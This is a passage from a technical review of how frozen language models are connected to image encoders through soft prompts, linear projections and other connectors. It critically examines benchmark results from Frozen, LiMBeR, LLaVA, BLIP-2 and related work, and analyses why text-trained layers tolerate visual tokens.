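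A score on this test therefore means little without a blind baseline, the same system without the image. To get one, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained Frozen again with every image blacked out. The encoder then receives the same black square each time and produces the same two vectors, so training can only find the two constant vectors that are most useful for writing captions in general. This is ordinary prompt tuning, with the encoder as a roundabout way of setting the prompt. (They call it prefix tuning, but the vectors enter only at the input layer.)

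| Version | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the captions | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Frozen, trained blind | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Whole system trained from scratch on the captions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The system trained from scratch learned only from captions and scored zero. Frozen's ability to answer questions at all must therefore come from the language model's earlier training on text, which presumably included many questions followed by answers.

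The fine-tuned version began with the same language model and could adapt it to pictures, but it did worse than Frozen and even worse than the blind version. With no examples, it only matched the score for always answering "yes". Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' explanation is that the captions contain far less text than the model first learned from, and fitting the weights to them damages more general abilities. This is good evidence for freezing a model when captions are the only new data, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning on pictures with questions and answers would compare.

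Little of Frozen's score depends on the image. Frozen scores 3.3 points higher than the blind version with no examples, 2.2 with one and 4.9 with four. Most of the benefit from the examples doesn't depend on the images either, since four examples raise Frozen's score by 8.7 points and the blind version's by 7.1.

Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) conclude in *VL-ICL Bench* that the examples mostly teach a model the expected style of answer, such as writing "unanswerable" instead of "I don't know". They gave six newer image-and-text models increasing numbers of examples on question answering and captioning. Scores rose modestly under the standard scoring, which for questions requires the model's wording to match the reference answer. The improvement almost disappeared when another language model judged the answers by meaning instead. Frozen's scores also depend on matching the wording, so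 learning the answer style probably explains much of its gain. It doesn't explain all of it, because Frozen kept improving after one example, while the blind version did not.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also mixed VQAv2's training questions into the caption data. Frozen then scored 48.4 with no examples in the prompt, while a blind version with the same training scored 39.1. The image's contribution rose to 9.3 points, so two visual tokens can carry more of the information the questions require than the encoder had learned to put into them from captions alone. Oscar, a system specialised for such tasks, scored 73.8.

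### Facts that the captions leave out

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also wanted to know whether a picture could help Frozen use facts that the language model had learned from text. The training captions help answer this because Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, replaced specific terms with general ones, such as a person's name with "person". If Frozen names a particular inventor, the language model probably learned the name from text.

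In their best-known example, the prompt pairs pictures of two inventions with the sentences "This was invented by Zacharias Janssen" and "This was invented by Thomas Edison". It ends with a picture of an aeroplane and the words "This was invented by", which Frozen completes with "the Wright brothers". On their account, the encoder supplies the information that the picture contains an aeroplane, and the language model supplies the fact about its inventors, which occurs in C4. That is plausible, but they selected this example, and they report needing about five random seeds to get samples that stayed on topic and didn't repeat the prompt. The Wright brothers would also be a reasonable guess after two other inventors, even without a picture.

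A larger test used the dataset from *OK-VQA* (2019), whose questions need knowledge from outside the image. One requires recognising a Christian church and knowing that such churches hold services on Sundays. *OK-VQA* also removed questions so that no single answer would be too common. Frozen scored 5.9, 9.7 and 12.6 with zero, one and four examples. With a 400-million-weight language model trained on the same text, it scored 4.0, 5.9 and 6.6.

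Tsimpoukelli and colleagues take this difference as evidence that Frozen draws on the language model's knowledge, since larger models know more facts. But larger models also tend to be better at following examples and giving answers in the right form. The gap widens from 1.9 points with no examples to 6.0 with four, which suggests that these abilities matter too.

Frozen's scores are also low enough to reach without pictures. A question-only model trained on the dataset's 9,009 training questions scored 14.93 in *OK-VQA*, although the two papers process answers slightly differently. Frozen beat its blind version by 2.6 points with no examples and by 2.5 with one. With four examples the blind version scored 0.0, which looks like a failure to produce usable answers, so the 12.6-point lead is a poor measure of what the picture adds.

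### A new name for a familiar thing

Frozen can caption a photograph of a dog because gradient descent has already adjusted the vectors for dog pictures until the frozen language model writes "dog". Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tested whether the model could connect a new word to a category of pictures from the prompt alone. The prompt shows a picture from one category with the text "This is a dax", and a picture from another with "This is a blicket". It then shows a new picture from one of the two categories, followed by "Question: What is this? Answer: This is a". Frozen must write the correct invented word and then stop. The researchers chose nonsense words because a language model already has associations with real words, and even with the numbers 0 and 1.

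The model was never trained to link a picture to "dax". To answer correctly, it has to match the new picture with the earlier picture of the same kind and repeat the word that went with it, without any change to its weights. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues argue that training on text prepared the model for this, because attention learns to connect words across sentences. The same frozen query and key matrices are used to match pictures. Each caption in training had only one picture, so the loss never directly rewarded matching one picture with another. Two dog pictures presumably get similar vectors because they call for similar captions.

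The captioning data used to train the encoder may well have included these kinds of objects, so only the names are certain to be new. In the table, "blind" means that Frozen was trained normally but tested without the images.

| Pictures per name | 2 invented names | 2 invented names, blind | 2 real names | 5 invented names | 5 invented names, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 18.6% |
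| 3 | 55.2% | 46.7% | 67.0% | 22.4% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 45.3% | 68.4% | 22.1% | 19.8% |

These are the figures in the published paper. In the preprint, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues gave 53.4%, 57.9% and 58.9% for two invented names.

Guessing at random between the two names would be right 50% of the time. The blind system scores lower because it sometimes writes neither name, so chance is the stricter comparison. With five pictures per name, Frozen scores 7.6 points above chance. All these scores depend on an instruction at the start of the prompt, "Answer with dax or blicket." Without it, accuracy with one picture per name was 29.0%.

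In Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' revised scores, five different pictures per name gave 57.6%, while a single picture repeated five times gave 58.6%. These scores do not support their claim that showing different pictures of a category helps more than repeating the same one. Varied pictures ought to help if the model were forming a general idea of a dax, so this result weakens that interpretation.

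With five invented names, Frozen scored close to the 20% expected from random guessing, and Tsimpoukelli and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do the task. ANIL, a method trained specifically to learn categories from a few pictures, reached 62.6% with five pictures per name. *SINC* (2023), which presents a rival method, attributes Frozen's poor result to its reliance on its language model. On this view, most of Frozen's strength comes from knowledge the model already had, which helps little when a few examples introduce something new.

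Newer systems have nearly solved a version of the test from Zong and colleagues' benchmark. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 100% for GPT-4.1 and 98.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B with four pictures per name. It describes the task as having five names, while Zong and colleagues say two. These results show that a model can learn invented names for pictures from its prompt. They are weak evidence of how well a frozen model can do so, because the comparisons do not isolate the effect of freezing.

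### Answering a question about a dax

Fast-VQA, another test by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, requires a harder use of a new word than repeating it. The prompt introduces "dax" and "blicket" with pictures as before, such as pictures of tables and vases. A new scene containing both objects follows, with the question "What is the dax made of?" The correct answer, "wood", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to connect "dax" with tables, find the table in the scene, and identify its material.

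Frozen's accuracy rose from 1.6% with no introductory pictures to 2.8% with one picture per name, 7.0% with three and 7.9% with five. A version trained blind never exceeded 1.3%. These percentages are low partly because the output must exactly match a single accepted answer. Accuracy was still low when real names replaced the invented ones, rising from 3.7% to 10.5%.

The improvement is stronger evidence that Frozen uses the pictures in its prompt than the VQAv2 gains are, because the introductory sentences contain no questions or answers to imitate and the blind version gained almost nothing from them. It is less clear that Frozen attaches each word to the right object. Pictures of tables and vases might make the model more likely to give answers that suit tables and vases, whichever one "dax" refers to. Swapping the two names in the prompt while keeping the same scene and question would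 help separate these explanations. A model that had learned the names should then describe the vase.

Going from three pictures per name to five added only 0.9 points, and Tsimpoukelli and colleagues report diminishing returns as the number of pictures grows. They suggest this may be because the model was trained on sequences with a single image and so handles prompts with several images less accurately.

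## How simple the map can be: linear projections, LLaVA and other small connectors

Frozen's training adjusted every layer of its image encoder to suit the language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was necessary. They froze image encoders and a language model that other groups had trained separately, then trained a single matrix to connect them. They call the method LiMBeR, short for linearly mapping between representation spaces.

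### One matrix between two frozen models

The language model is GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and learned only from text. Its token embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. One of the encoders is a version of CLIP, which turns an image into a 12 by 12 grid of vectors with 3,072 numbers each. The matrix, which contains about 12.6 million numbers, converts each vector to the size of a token embedding, so GPT-J receives 144 visual tokens followed by the caption. Merullo and colleagues trained the matrix on Conceptual Captions with the same loss as Frozen, for 15,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each, or about ten passes through the data.

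They restricted the map to a matrix because a matrix can do so little. It can rotate, stretch and add up the encoder's coordinates, but it cannot make the effect of one coordinate depend on another. Suppose an encoder describes each picture with two numbers:

| Picture | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Green apple | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red car | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
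| Green car | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

In encoder A, the second number is the colour, and a matrix can copy it into whatever direction the language model uses for redness. Encoder B also gives four different vectors, so it loses no information. But its two red vectors add up to zero, and so do its two green ones. Any linear function therefore has the same average over red things as over green things, so no matrix can extract the colour. A small nonlinear network could extract it by multiplying the two numbers.

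Merullo and colleagues hypothesized that image encoders and language models represent concepts in the same way up to a linear map. If so, one matrix should be enough for GPT-J to describe a picture, and it was when CLIP was the encoder. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the captions scored 54.9 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative words. MAGMA, which uses the same encoder and language model but also trains the encoder and adds small trainable layers inside GPT-J, scored 47.5 when Merullo and colleagues trained it and 52.1 in its released version.

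### Encoders that learned from words do better

The main experiment compares encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP learned to match images with whole captions. NF-ResNet-50, the same type of encoder as Frozen's, learned to sort images into categories that correspond to nouns. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels. The fourth encoder is BEIT with further training to classify images, and two controls have random weights.

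The question-answering scores below are for VQAv2 with four worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of animal photographs whose captions name the animal.

| Encoder | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions | Animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59% |
| BEIT, then trained to classify | 51.0 | not reported | not reported |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13% |
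| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4% |
| No image | not applicable | 37.0 | not applicable |

The results with random encoders show that the matrix cannot produce good captions by itself (BEIT with random weights scored 5.2). The encoder's output must already contain the information, in a form that a matrix can use.

The comparison between the two versions of BEIT is the most informative because they share a design, whereas the other encoders differ in design, training data and number of visual tokens (two for NF-ResNet, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT). Learning to classify images more than doubled BEIT's caption score.

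Training the NF-ResNet encoder along with the matrix, as in Frozen, gave a caption score of 35.3, no better than leaving the encoder fixed. This is only weak evidence against training the encoder, because its learning rate was 400 times smaller than the matrix's.

### Which questions the image helps with

On VQAv2, CLIP beats the blind baseline, which gets no image, by only 3.3 points, and BEIT scores below that baseline. These are averages, and the results vary widely by type of question.

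| Question begins | No image | BEIT | NF-ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is | 10.2 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| What room is | 15.0 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| What sport is | 22.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| What color is the | 30.5 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 40.3 |
| How many | 33.6 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| Is this | 62.4 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 57.1 |

CLIP's vectors give GPT-J a lot of information about what kind of thing is in the picture, but they worsen its answers to counting and yes/no questions, which make up a large part of the dataset.

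One possible reason is the number of visual tokens. With four examples and a new question, BEIT adds 980 to the prompt and CLIP adds 720, while NF-ResNet adds only ten and does no harm. A long run of unfamiliar vectors may make it harder for the frozen model to copy the style of the example answers. BEIT's overall score fits this explanation, since it rose from 24.9 with no examples to about 34 with one, then fell to 31.7 with four. MAGMA, like CLIP, uses 144 visual tokens per picture, but it has trained layers inside GPT-J, and it scored 32.0 on "how many" and 65.8 on "is this". Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of visual tokens, so this explanation remains a guess.

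### Names and resemblances

In the animal test, GPT-J captioned 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. When a caption named the wrong animal, Merullo and colleagues used a standard measure of how close that word was to the right one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The similarity averaged about 0.8 for CLIP, NF-ResNet and BEIT alike. The researchers conclude that BEIT passes on coarse properties, such as being large or furry, but not the category a noun names.

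The similarity figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because all 50 animals are mammals and even one chosen at random scores 0.76. The dataset also lists 85 properties, such as stripes, claws and living in the jungle, and comparing these separates the encoders from chance more clearly. Merullo and colleagues measured how closely the properties of the animals named in the captions matched those of the real animal, with 1 as a perfect match. BEIT scored 0.89, compared with 0.71 for random choices and 0.98 for CLIP. These scores include captions that named the correct animal, but BEIT produced few of those.

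The accuracy figures are probably a little low for every encoder. The scoring checked captions one word at a time, which would explain why no encoder was ever marked right on the two-word label "polar bear". CLIP's answers that were marked wrong for that label had a similarity of 0.96, about what one would expect if the captions did mention a bear.

BEIT's weakness with names seems to come from the encoder more than from the projection matrix. Merullo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect particular objects from the encoders' outputs, and captions generally mentioned the objects that the classifiers could detect. This fits how the encoders were trained. BEIT learned to fill in missing patches, which rarely requires telling apart two animals that look alike, while an encoder trained to classify images has to separate them whenever they have different names.

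Captions can also make the transfer look better than it is. If the vectors convey only "beach", GPT-J may add that someone is building a sandcastle, because sandcastles often follow beaches in text. Merullo and colleagues call this LM runoff. When the added detail happens to be true, the caption wrongly suggests that the model received it from the image. They consider the problem limited, but it could still exaggerate the differences between encoders, because GPT-J can guess the rest better when an encoder conveys the main subject correctly.

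### What a successful matrix shows

Merullo and colleagues take their results as evidence that image and text models organise concepts in similar ways, but there is a less ambitious explanation. Suppose an encoder places all pictures of apples near one point, all pictures of cars near another, and so on for several hundred categories. With thousands of coordinates, these points can easily be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then, whatever vector we choose for each point, some matrix sends every point to its chosen vector. Training could therefore learn where to send apples and cars separately, even if the encoder's arrangement of categories had nothing in common with GPT-J's.

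On this account, the matrix works because the encoder separates categories and GPT-J responds to well-chosen vectors. This fits the large gain from training BEIT to classify. It is also consistent with BEIT's near misses, because a linear map sends nearby points to nearby points. If the encoder puts similar-looking animals close together, GPT-J will tend to confuse them.

Merullo and colleagues also compared the arrangements directly, using pictures and captions of ten animals. They measured how similar each model's vectors for the different animals were, then checked whether these similarities correlated across models. The correlation between GPT-J and the image encoders was very low. They do not put much weight on this, because BEIT scored as unusually similar to an untrained network on the same measure. Leaving some categories out of the training captions would be a more decisive test,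 since the matrix would have a basis for naming them only if it relied on a shared arrangement rather than having learned each category separately.

### LLaVA's two training stages

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the same kind of connection to build LLaVA, an assistant that can discuss a picture. One matrix connects a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model trained for chat. Training has two stages, and the language model is frozen only in the first.

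The first stage uses 595,000 image-caption pairs. Each example consists of an image, a request to describe it briefly, and the original caption as the answer. Training updates only the matrix, while the encoder and language model stay fixed. Liu and colleagues compare this to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen model.

The second stage uses 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about images. GPT-4 wrote them from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. This stage trains the matrix and all of Vicuna's weights, while the encoder stays fixed. LLaVA's published results come from the model after this stage, so they don't show what a frozen language model can do with visual tokens.

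*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, gives an example from just after the first training stage, when the language model was still frozen. Asked about the colour of a man's shirt, the model answered in a full sentence. When the prompt also asked for a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." In this example, at least, the frozen model could still follow a written instruction with visual tokens in its input. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training only the projection matrix in the second stage was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, although it took longer.

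### What freezing costs

*Vision-Flan* (2024) measured the effect of freezing in the second stage of training by changing only which parts of the model were trained in that stage. The model has LLaVA's overall design, with a small network as the projector and the 13-billion-weight version of Vicuna as the language model. MM-Bench is a multiple-choice test, MME consists of yes/no questions, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture.

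| Trained in the second stage | MM-Bench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0 | 936 | 51.9 |
| Projector only | 52.4 | 1,107 | 83.3 |
| Language model only | 69.2 | 1,496 | 85.6 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1,538 | 85.9 |

Training the language model greatly improved scores on MM-Bench and MME, and training the projector as well added almost nothing. *Vision-Flan* concludes that the second stage mainly teaches the language model to understand visual features that the projector already supplies. But the second stage also teaches the model what form its answers should take, which may account for part of the gain.

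On POPE, the frozen model scored within 2.6 points of the fully trained one, so detecting whether an object is present seems to need little more than a good projector.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, kept the language model frozen through both stages of training. They connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion weights, using a linear map that produces 256 visual tokens per image. The training data was the same as LLaVA-1.5's. They froze Gemma to study its internal features, which training would have altered, but they also ran standard benchmarks.

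| Benchmark | CLIP-Gemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2 billion, frozen | 7 billion, trained | 7 billion, trained |
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 39.6 | not reported | 62.0 |
| MME, perception | 920 | 832 | 1,506 |
| MME, cognition | 291 | 244 | 302 |
| POPE, accuracy | 72.6 | 69.2 | 87.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended answers) | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 |

CLIP-Gemma beats the original LLaVA on three of these tests with a much smaller, frozen language model, likely because its training data included VQAv2. LLaVA's training had no short-answer questions, and Liu and colleagues found that adding VQAv2 alone raised its MME score from 810 to 1,197.

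The comparison with LLaVA-1.5 is fairer in this respect, and CLIP-Gemma is far behind it on GQA and MME perception. Some of the gap comes from LLaVA-1.5 using a two-layer network instead of a linear map, and larger images, but these changes added only 0.5 and 1.1 points on GQA in Liu and colleagues' step-by-step results. The other differences are the size of the language model and the freezing, and these results can't separate their effects. *Vision-Flan*, which held size constant, suggests that freezing accounts for a good part of the gap.

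### Other ways to connect an encoder

A linear map can work with very few visual tokens. In *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) give the frozen language model OPT-6.7B one vector per image. Their system, FROMAGe, trained in a day on a single GPU. It also learns a special output token and linear maps for finding a matching image from the language model's final vector.

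In one test, FROMAGe had to find the last picture of a five-picture story. With only the five captions, its first choice was right 13.2% of the time. Adding the four earlier pictures raised this to 18.2%, so the frozen model used them as well as the text. Unlike Frozen, FROMAGe had practice attending to the right image during training, because half of its captioning examples joined two image-caption pairs.

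The next simplest connector is a two-layer network. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing a matrix with one raised the GQA score from 46.8 to 47.3 and the MME score from 1,324 to 1,355. These small gains suggest that the matrix did not limit the system much, although training the language model afterwards may have compensated for the matrix's limits.

Other connectors reduce the number of visual tokens. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) places a transformer called the Q-Former between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, called queries, that collect information from the encoder's output through attention. The language model receives 32 visual tokens regardless of the image's size.

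The Q-Former has 188 million weights and starts from BERT, an earlier language model. It first trains on 129 million images without the large language model, learning to match images with captions and to write captions itself. This trains the queries to extract information that text tends to mention. Then a linear layer connects the Q-Former to the frozen language model, and training continues with the usual caption loss. BLIP-2 shows well what frozen models can do, but it is poor evidence that image and text spaces match, because the Q-Former can do much of the translation.

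With no examples in the prompt, BLIP-2 scored up to 65.0 on VQAv2, more than twice Frozen's score. The choice of language model mattered a great deal:

| Frozen language model | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 52.3 | 34.6 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| FlanT5-XL | 63.0 | 44.2 |
| FlanT5-XXL | 65.0 | 44.7 |

FlanT5 is a version of T5 trained to follow written instructions. FlanT5-XL is smaller than the larger OPT model but scored about ten points higher on VQAv2. The two families also differ in design, but the result suggests that a frozen model's ability to answer questions about text carries over to questions about pictures.

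InstructBLIP extends BLIP-2 by training the Q-Former on instructions, still with a frozen language model. Its 13-billion-weight version scored 49.5 on GQA, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.4 before its training included GQA's own questions. With a powerful connector and enough data, freezing the language model may therefore lower scores only slightly on this kind of test. But Liu and colleagues note that InstructBLIP answered only "yes" when asked whether a picture was unusual and to explain in detail. They think the Q-Former's output has to control the length of the answer, as a prefix would, and may not have the capacity to do so.

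All these connectors supply vectors at the input without changing the language model's computation. *Flamingo* (2022) keeps the language model's original weights frozen but inserts new layers between the existing ones so that the text positions can attend to the image. A learned gate scales each new layer's output before it joins the residual stream. In the largest version, these layers add 10 billion trained weights to a frozen model of 70 billion.

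Flamingo's new layers have their own query and key matrices, so training can create new ways of matching words with parts of an image. Soft prompts and visual tokens cannot do this, and Flamingo's results are therefore not evidence about how an unchanged language model reads new inputs. The additions also did not guarantee better scores. The largest Flamingo scored 56.3 on VQAv2 with no example images, below BLIP-2's best.

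### Connectors that can only mix words

A matrix can send an image anywhere in the input space, including regions far from any word. The connector in *AlignVLM* (Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) restricts its output to the region between the token embeddings. For each part of an image, it computes a positive weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the visual token is the weighted average of those tokens' embeddings.

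Masry and colleagues tested the restricted connector with a 3-billion-weight Llama model on nine benchmarks of documents, tables and charts. It averaged 58.8, compared with 53.1 for a small unrestricted network and 50.7 for a query-based connector. When they added random noise to the encoder's output, the restricted connector's average fell only to 57.1, while the unrestricted network's fell to 27.5.

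The paper attributes this to keeping the vectors in a region that the language model learned to process from text. The restricted connector also normalises its vectors twice, which could itself reduce the effect of noise, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also does not show which vectors work best for a frozen model, because the language model was trained along with the connector at every stage.

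Each language model has its own embeddings, so a matrix trained for one is useless for another, but a description of an image as weights on words can transfer between models. Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, trained a connector that produces such descriptions with a language model of half a billion parameters, using 19,200 common tokens shared by two model families. They then attached it to models with up to 14 billion parameters without repeating the first training stage, and report nearly the same performance. The larger models still went through the second stage, which trained their own parameters.

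### Freezing in current systems

Most systems now freeze the language model only briefly, if at all. Liao and colleagues describe LLaVA's recipe as the mainstream one in 2025. It trains the connector in a short first stage, then trains the whole model to follow instructions. Masry and colleagues dropped the frozen first stage because training everything from the start gave better results and made the connector's training more stable. Connectors at the input are still common. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) lists LLaVA and Qwen2-VL among the models that use them, while Llama 3.2 uses added cross-attention.

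## Why layers trained on text tolerate vectors unlike any word

A projector's output vectors are very different from word embeddings in both length and direction. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 have an average length of about 40, compared with about 1.1 for word embeddings. No text could have given the model such inputs during training, yet its fixed layers turn them into captions and answers.

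There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The projector may turn images into vectors so close to those of words that the layers never receive anything new. The model may process images separately, through weights that text rarely uses and that happen to suit images. Or the transformer architecture may allow the same weights to handle both kinds of input. Shukor and Cord (2024) tried to decide between these three explanations in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*. A fourth, the convergence hypothesis, is that image and language models independently learn similar structure, so a simple map can align them.

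### Pictures, video and sound in frozen models

Shukor and Cord studied three frozen language models with about 7 billion weights each: OPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. In their single-task set-up, each dataset has its own connector, a small transformer that condenses the output of an image, video or audio encoder into about ten vectors. Most of their analysis used encoders that had not been trained on captions. In their multitask set-up, one connector serves many image datasets, as in LLaVA-1.5, except that Vicuna stays frozen. The systems worked well. OPT with single-task connectors scored 63.5 on VQAv2 and 68.2 CIDEr on AudioCaps, a set of captioned sounds.

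Shukor and Cord averaged the vectors of each image and of each caption after every layer, then compared the directions of these averages. The averages for different captions pointed in similar directions, forming what they call a narrow cone, and so did the averages for different images. But the similarity between images and text in Vicuna's residual stream was only about 0.1. Images, video and audio also had separate cones. The logit lens gave different vocabulary distributions for text and for the other inputs, and the distributions grew further apart across the layers.

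They conclude that the connector doesn't fully translate its inputs into words. The averages exaggerate the separation somewhat, because the cones were much less marked when they used the median similarity between individual vectors. Vectors in a separate cone can also still have word-like content. Suppose the toy model from earlier had a fourth coordinate that none of its units reads. The vector (4, 3, 0, 20) has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to "apples", now (4, 3, 0, 0), but the fruit and colour units compute the same values for both. If all visual tokens shared a large component like this, they would form their own cone and could still activate the model's features for apples and redness.

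### What happens to a vector that is too long

The image, video and audio vectors were also longer than the text vectors, throughout the model in the single-task set-up and in the early layers of the LLaVA variants. They changed direction much more slowly from layer to layer. Normalisation helps explain both facts.

Before each attention or feed-forward step, Llama-style models apply

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

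where g is a learned scale for each coordinate. (GPT-2 and OPT use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.) Take the toy vector for "apples" and a copy 40 times as long, with g set to 1:

(4, 3, 0) / 2.89 = (1.39, 1.04, 0)

(160, 120, 0) / 115.5 = (1.39, 1.04, 0)

The layer receives the same input in both cases, so it computes the same output.

But normalisation applies only to the copy that the layer reads. The residual stream keeps the original vector, and the layer adds its output to that. Say the output is (0, 0, 5). The short vector becomes (4, 3, 5), which is a turn of 45 degrees. The long one becomes (160, 120, 5) and turns by 1.4 degrees. In general, if the layer's output has length C and makes an angle φ with the vector x, the turn θ is given by

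tan θ = C sin φ / (‖x‖ + C cos φ)

Li and colleagues derive this formula and call the effect representational inertia. Slow change is therefore not a sign that the layers are failing to process the image, since the layer in the example did exactly the same work on both vectors.

The effect does limit what the layers can build up at the image's positions. When the next layer normalises again, the third coordinate comes out as 1.22 for the short vector and 0.04 for the long one, so what the previous layer added to the long vector hardly affects the next layer's input. Each layer gets nearly the vector that the projector supplied. Attention can still carry information from that vector to later words, because the keys and values come from the normalised copy. Shukor and Cord also found that skipping many of the feed-forward computations for visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 lowered scores only slightly,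 which fits this account. The effect may also explain why the vectors grew longer as the single-task connectors trained, since the layers alter a longer vector proportionally less.

Li and colleagues consider the inertia harmful. They added a normalisation layer after the projector so that visual tokens start out with the same length as word vectors, and the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0 with Llama-3.2-3B. But the largest gain, eight points, was on MMLU, which has no images. A frozen model's score there could not have changed, so their training must have changed the language model, and the result doesn't measure how much excess length harms a frozen one. Length also isn't the only factor in how fast tokens turn, since visual tokens in Ovis 2.5 are 46 times as long as word vectors but turn about as fast.

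### Do images and text use the same weights?

To test for separate routes, Shukor and Cord used Wanda, a method for finding weights that a model can do without. It runs a few hundred examples through the model and scores each weight:

score = |W_ij| × ‖x_j‖

W_ij is the weight, and ‖x_j‖ is the overall size, across the examples, of the number that weight multiplies. Keeping the highest-scoring weights gives a mask, a list of the weights that matter most for that kind of input. For image datasets, Shukor and Cord computed the scores from the image vectors alone, without the questions. The overlap of two masks is the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one.

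The table compares the mask for GQA's images with three others. The last column converts the overlap into the share of one mask's weights that also appear in the other.

| Compared with images from GQA | Overlap | Weights in common |
|---|---|---|
| Images from VQAv2 | 0.69 | 82% |
| Sounds from AudioCaps | 0.67 | 80% |
| Captions from COCO, as text | 0.65 | 79% |

Pruning keeps largely the same weights whether the input is images, sound or text, which is evidence against separate routes. But the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Shukor and Cord removed 30% of the weights in some tests and 50% in others. Two random masks that each keep 70% of the weights would already share about 70% of the weights they keep, and masks that keep half would share about 50%. The scoring formula raises the overlap further because every score depends partly on the size of the weight. A weight of 4 will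 nearly always score higher than a weight of 0.1, even when images and text activate the larger weight's input quite differently.

A high overlap also reveals little about mechanism, because a mask shows which weights matter but not what they compute for a given input. The toy model's colour unit, for example, uses the same two weights for apples and bananas but produces opposite outputs, 3 and −3.

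Swapping masks is a more direct test. With 30% of the weights removed, captioning lost only about one CIDEr point when the mask came from OK-VQA's images instead of the captioning data. Masks from other modalities, including plain text, also cost little. Some of this ease may come from the model having many weights that no task needs. Shukor and Cord went further and kept only the weights that appeared in all of their masks, which removed 47% of the model. A random mask of that size reduced every score to practically zero, so the shared weights clearly matter. But they were not enough for every task:

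| OPT with | VQAv2 | COCO captions | AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 63.5 | 132.8 | 68.2 |
| Half the weights, chosen for the task | 55.3 | 126.8 | 59.0 |
| Only weights shared by all masks (53%) | 51.8 | 106.8 | 23.2 |

Describing sounds evidently relies on some weights that other tasks don't need. The LLaVA variants also suggest some specialisation, with an overlap of about 0.6 between images and text, compared with 0.95 between image datasets and 0.87 between text datasets. The single-task figures probably hide this difference, because each dataset has its own connector and even two image tasks give the model rather different vectors. Shukor and Cord accept that some weights may specialise in one modality, and think this is more likely in the multitask models. Overall, the evidence suggests that modalities mostly share weights rather than use separate routes, though some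 weights may be specialised.

They also found that images and text were more alike inside a layer than in the residual stream. In Vicuna, the similarity was about 0.45 inside the layer and 0.1 in the residual stream, and it was highest just after the attention step. They suggest this is because each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds a small correction to it. The image and text streams stay different because they start out different, but their corrections point in similar directions and gradually bring them closer. This similarity grew as the connectors trained, and models with more of it did better on benchmarks.

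Part of the similarity may come from attention. The caption follows the image in the same sequence, so attention copies values from the image into the caption's positions. Shukor and Cord attribute the similarity mainly to the architecture, but every language model they tested had also been trained extensively on text. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of training requires testing an untrained transformer.

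### How much the architecture does by itself

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) kept GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weights fixed while adapting it to classify images, predict how proteins fold, and solve puzzles with bits and lists. The model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on each task. They suggested that training on text produces attention layers that are useful for sequences of any kind.

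GPT-2 was not completely frozen in these experiments. Lu and colleagues trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings, and the scales and offsets of the normalisation in every layer. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, these made up under 0.1% of the weights. Training only the output layer gave 25% accuracy. Also training the normalisation parameters raised this to 54%, adding the input layer raised it to 60%, and adding the position embeddings raised it to 68%. When they left GPT-2's normalisation unchanged, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 55.0% for a random transformer treated the same way.

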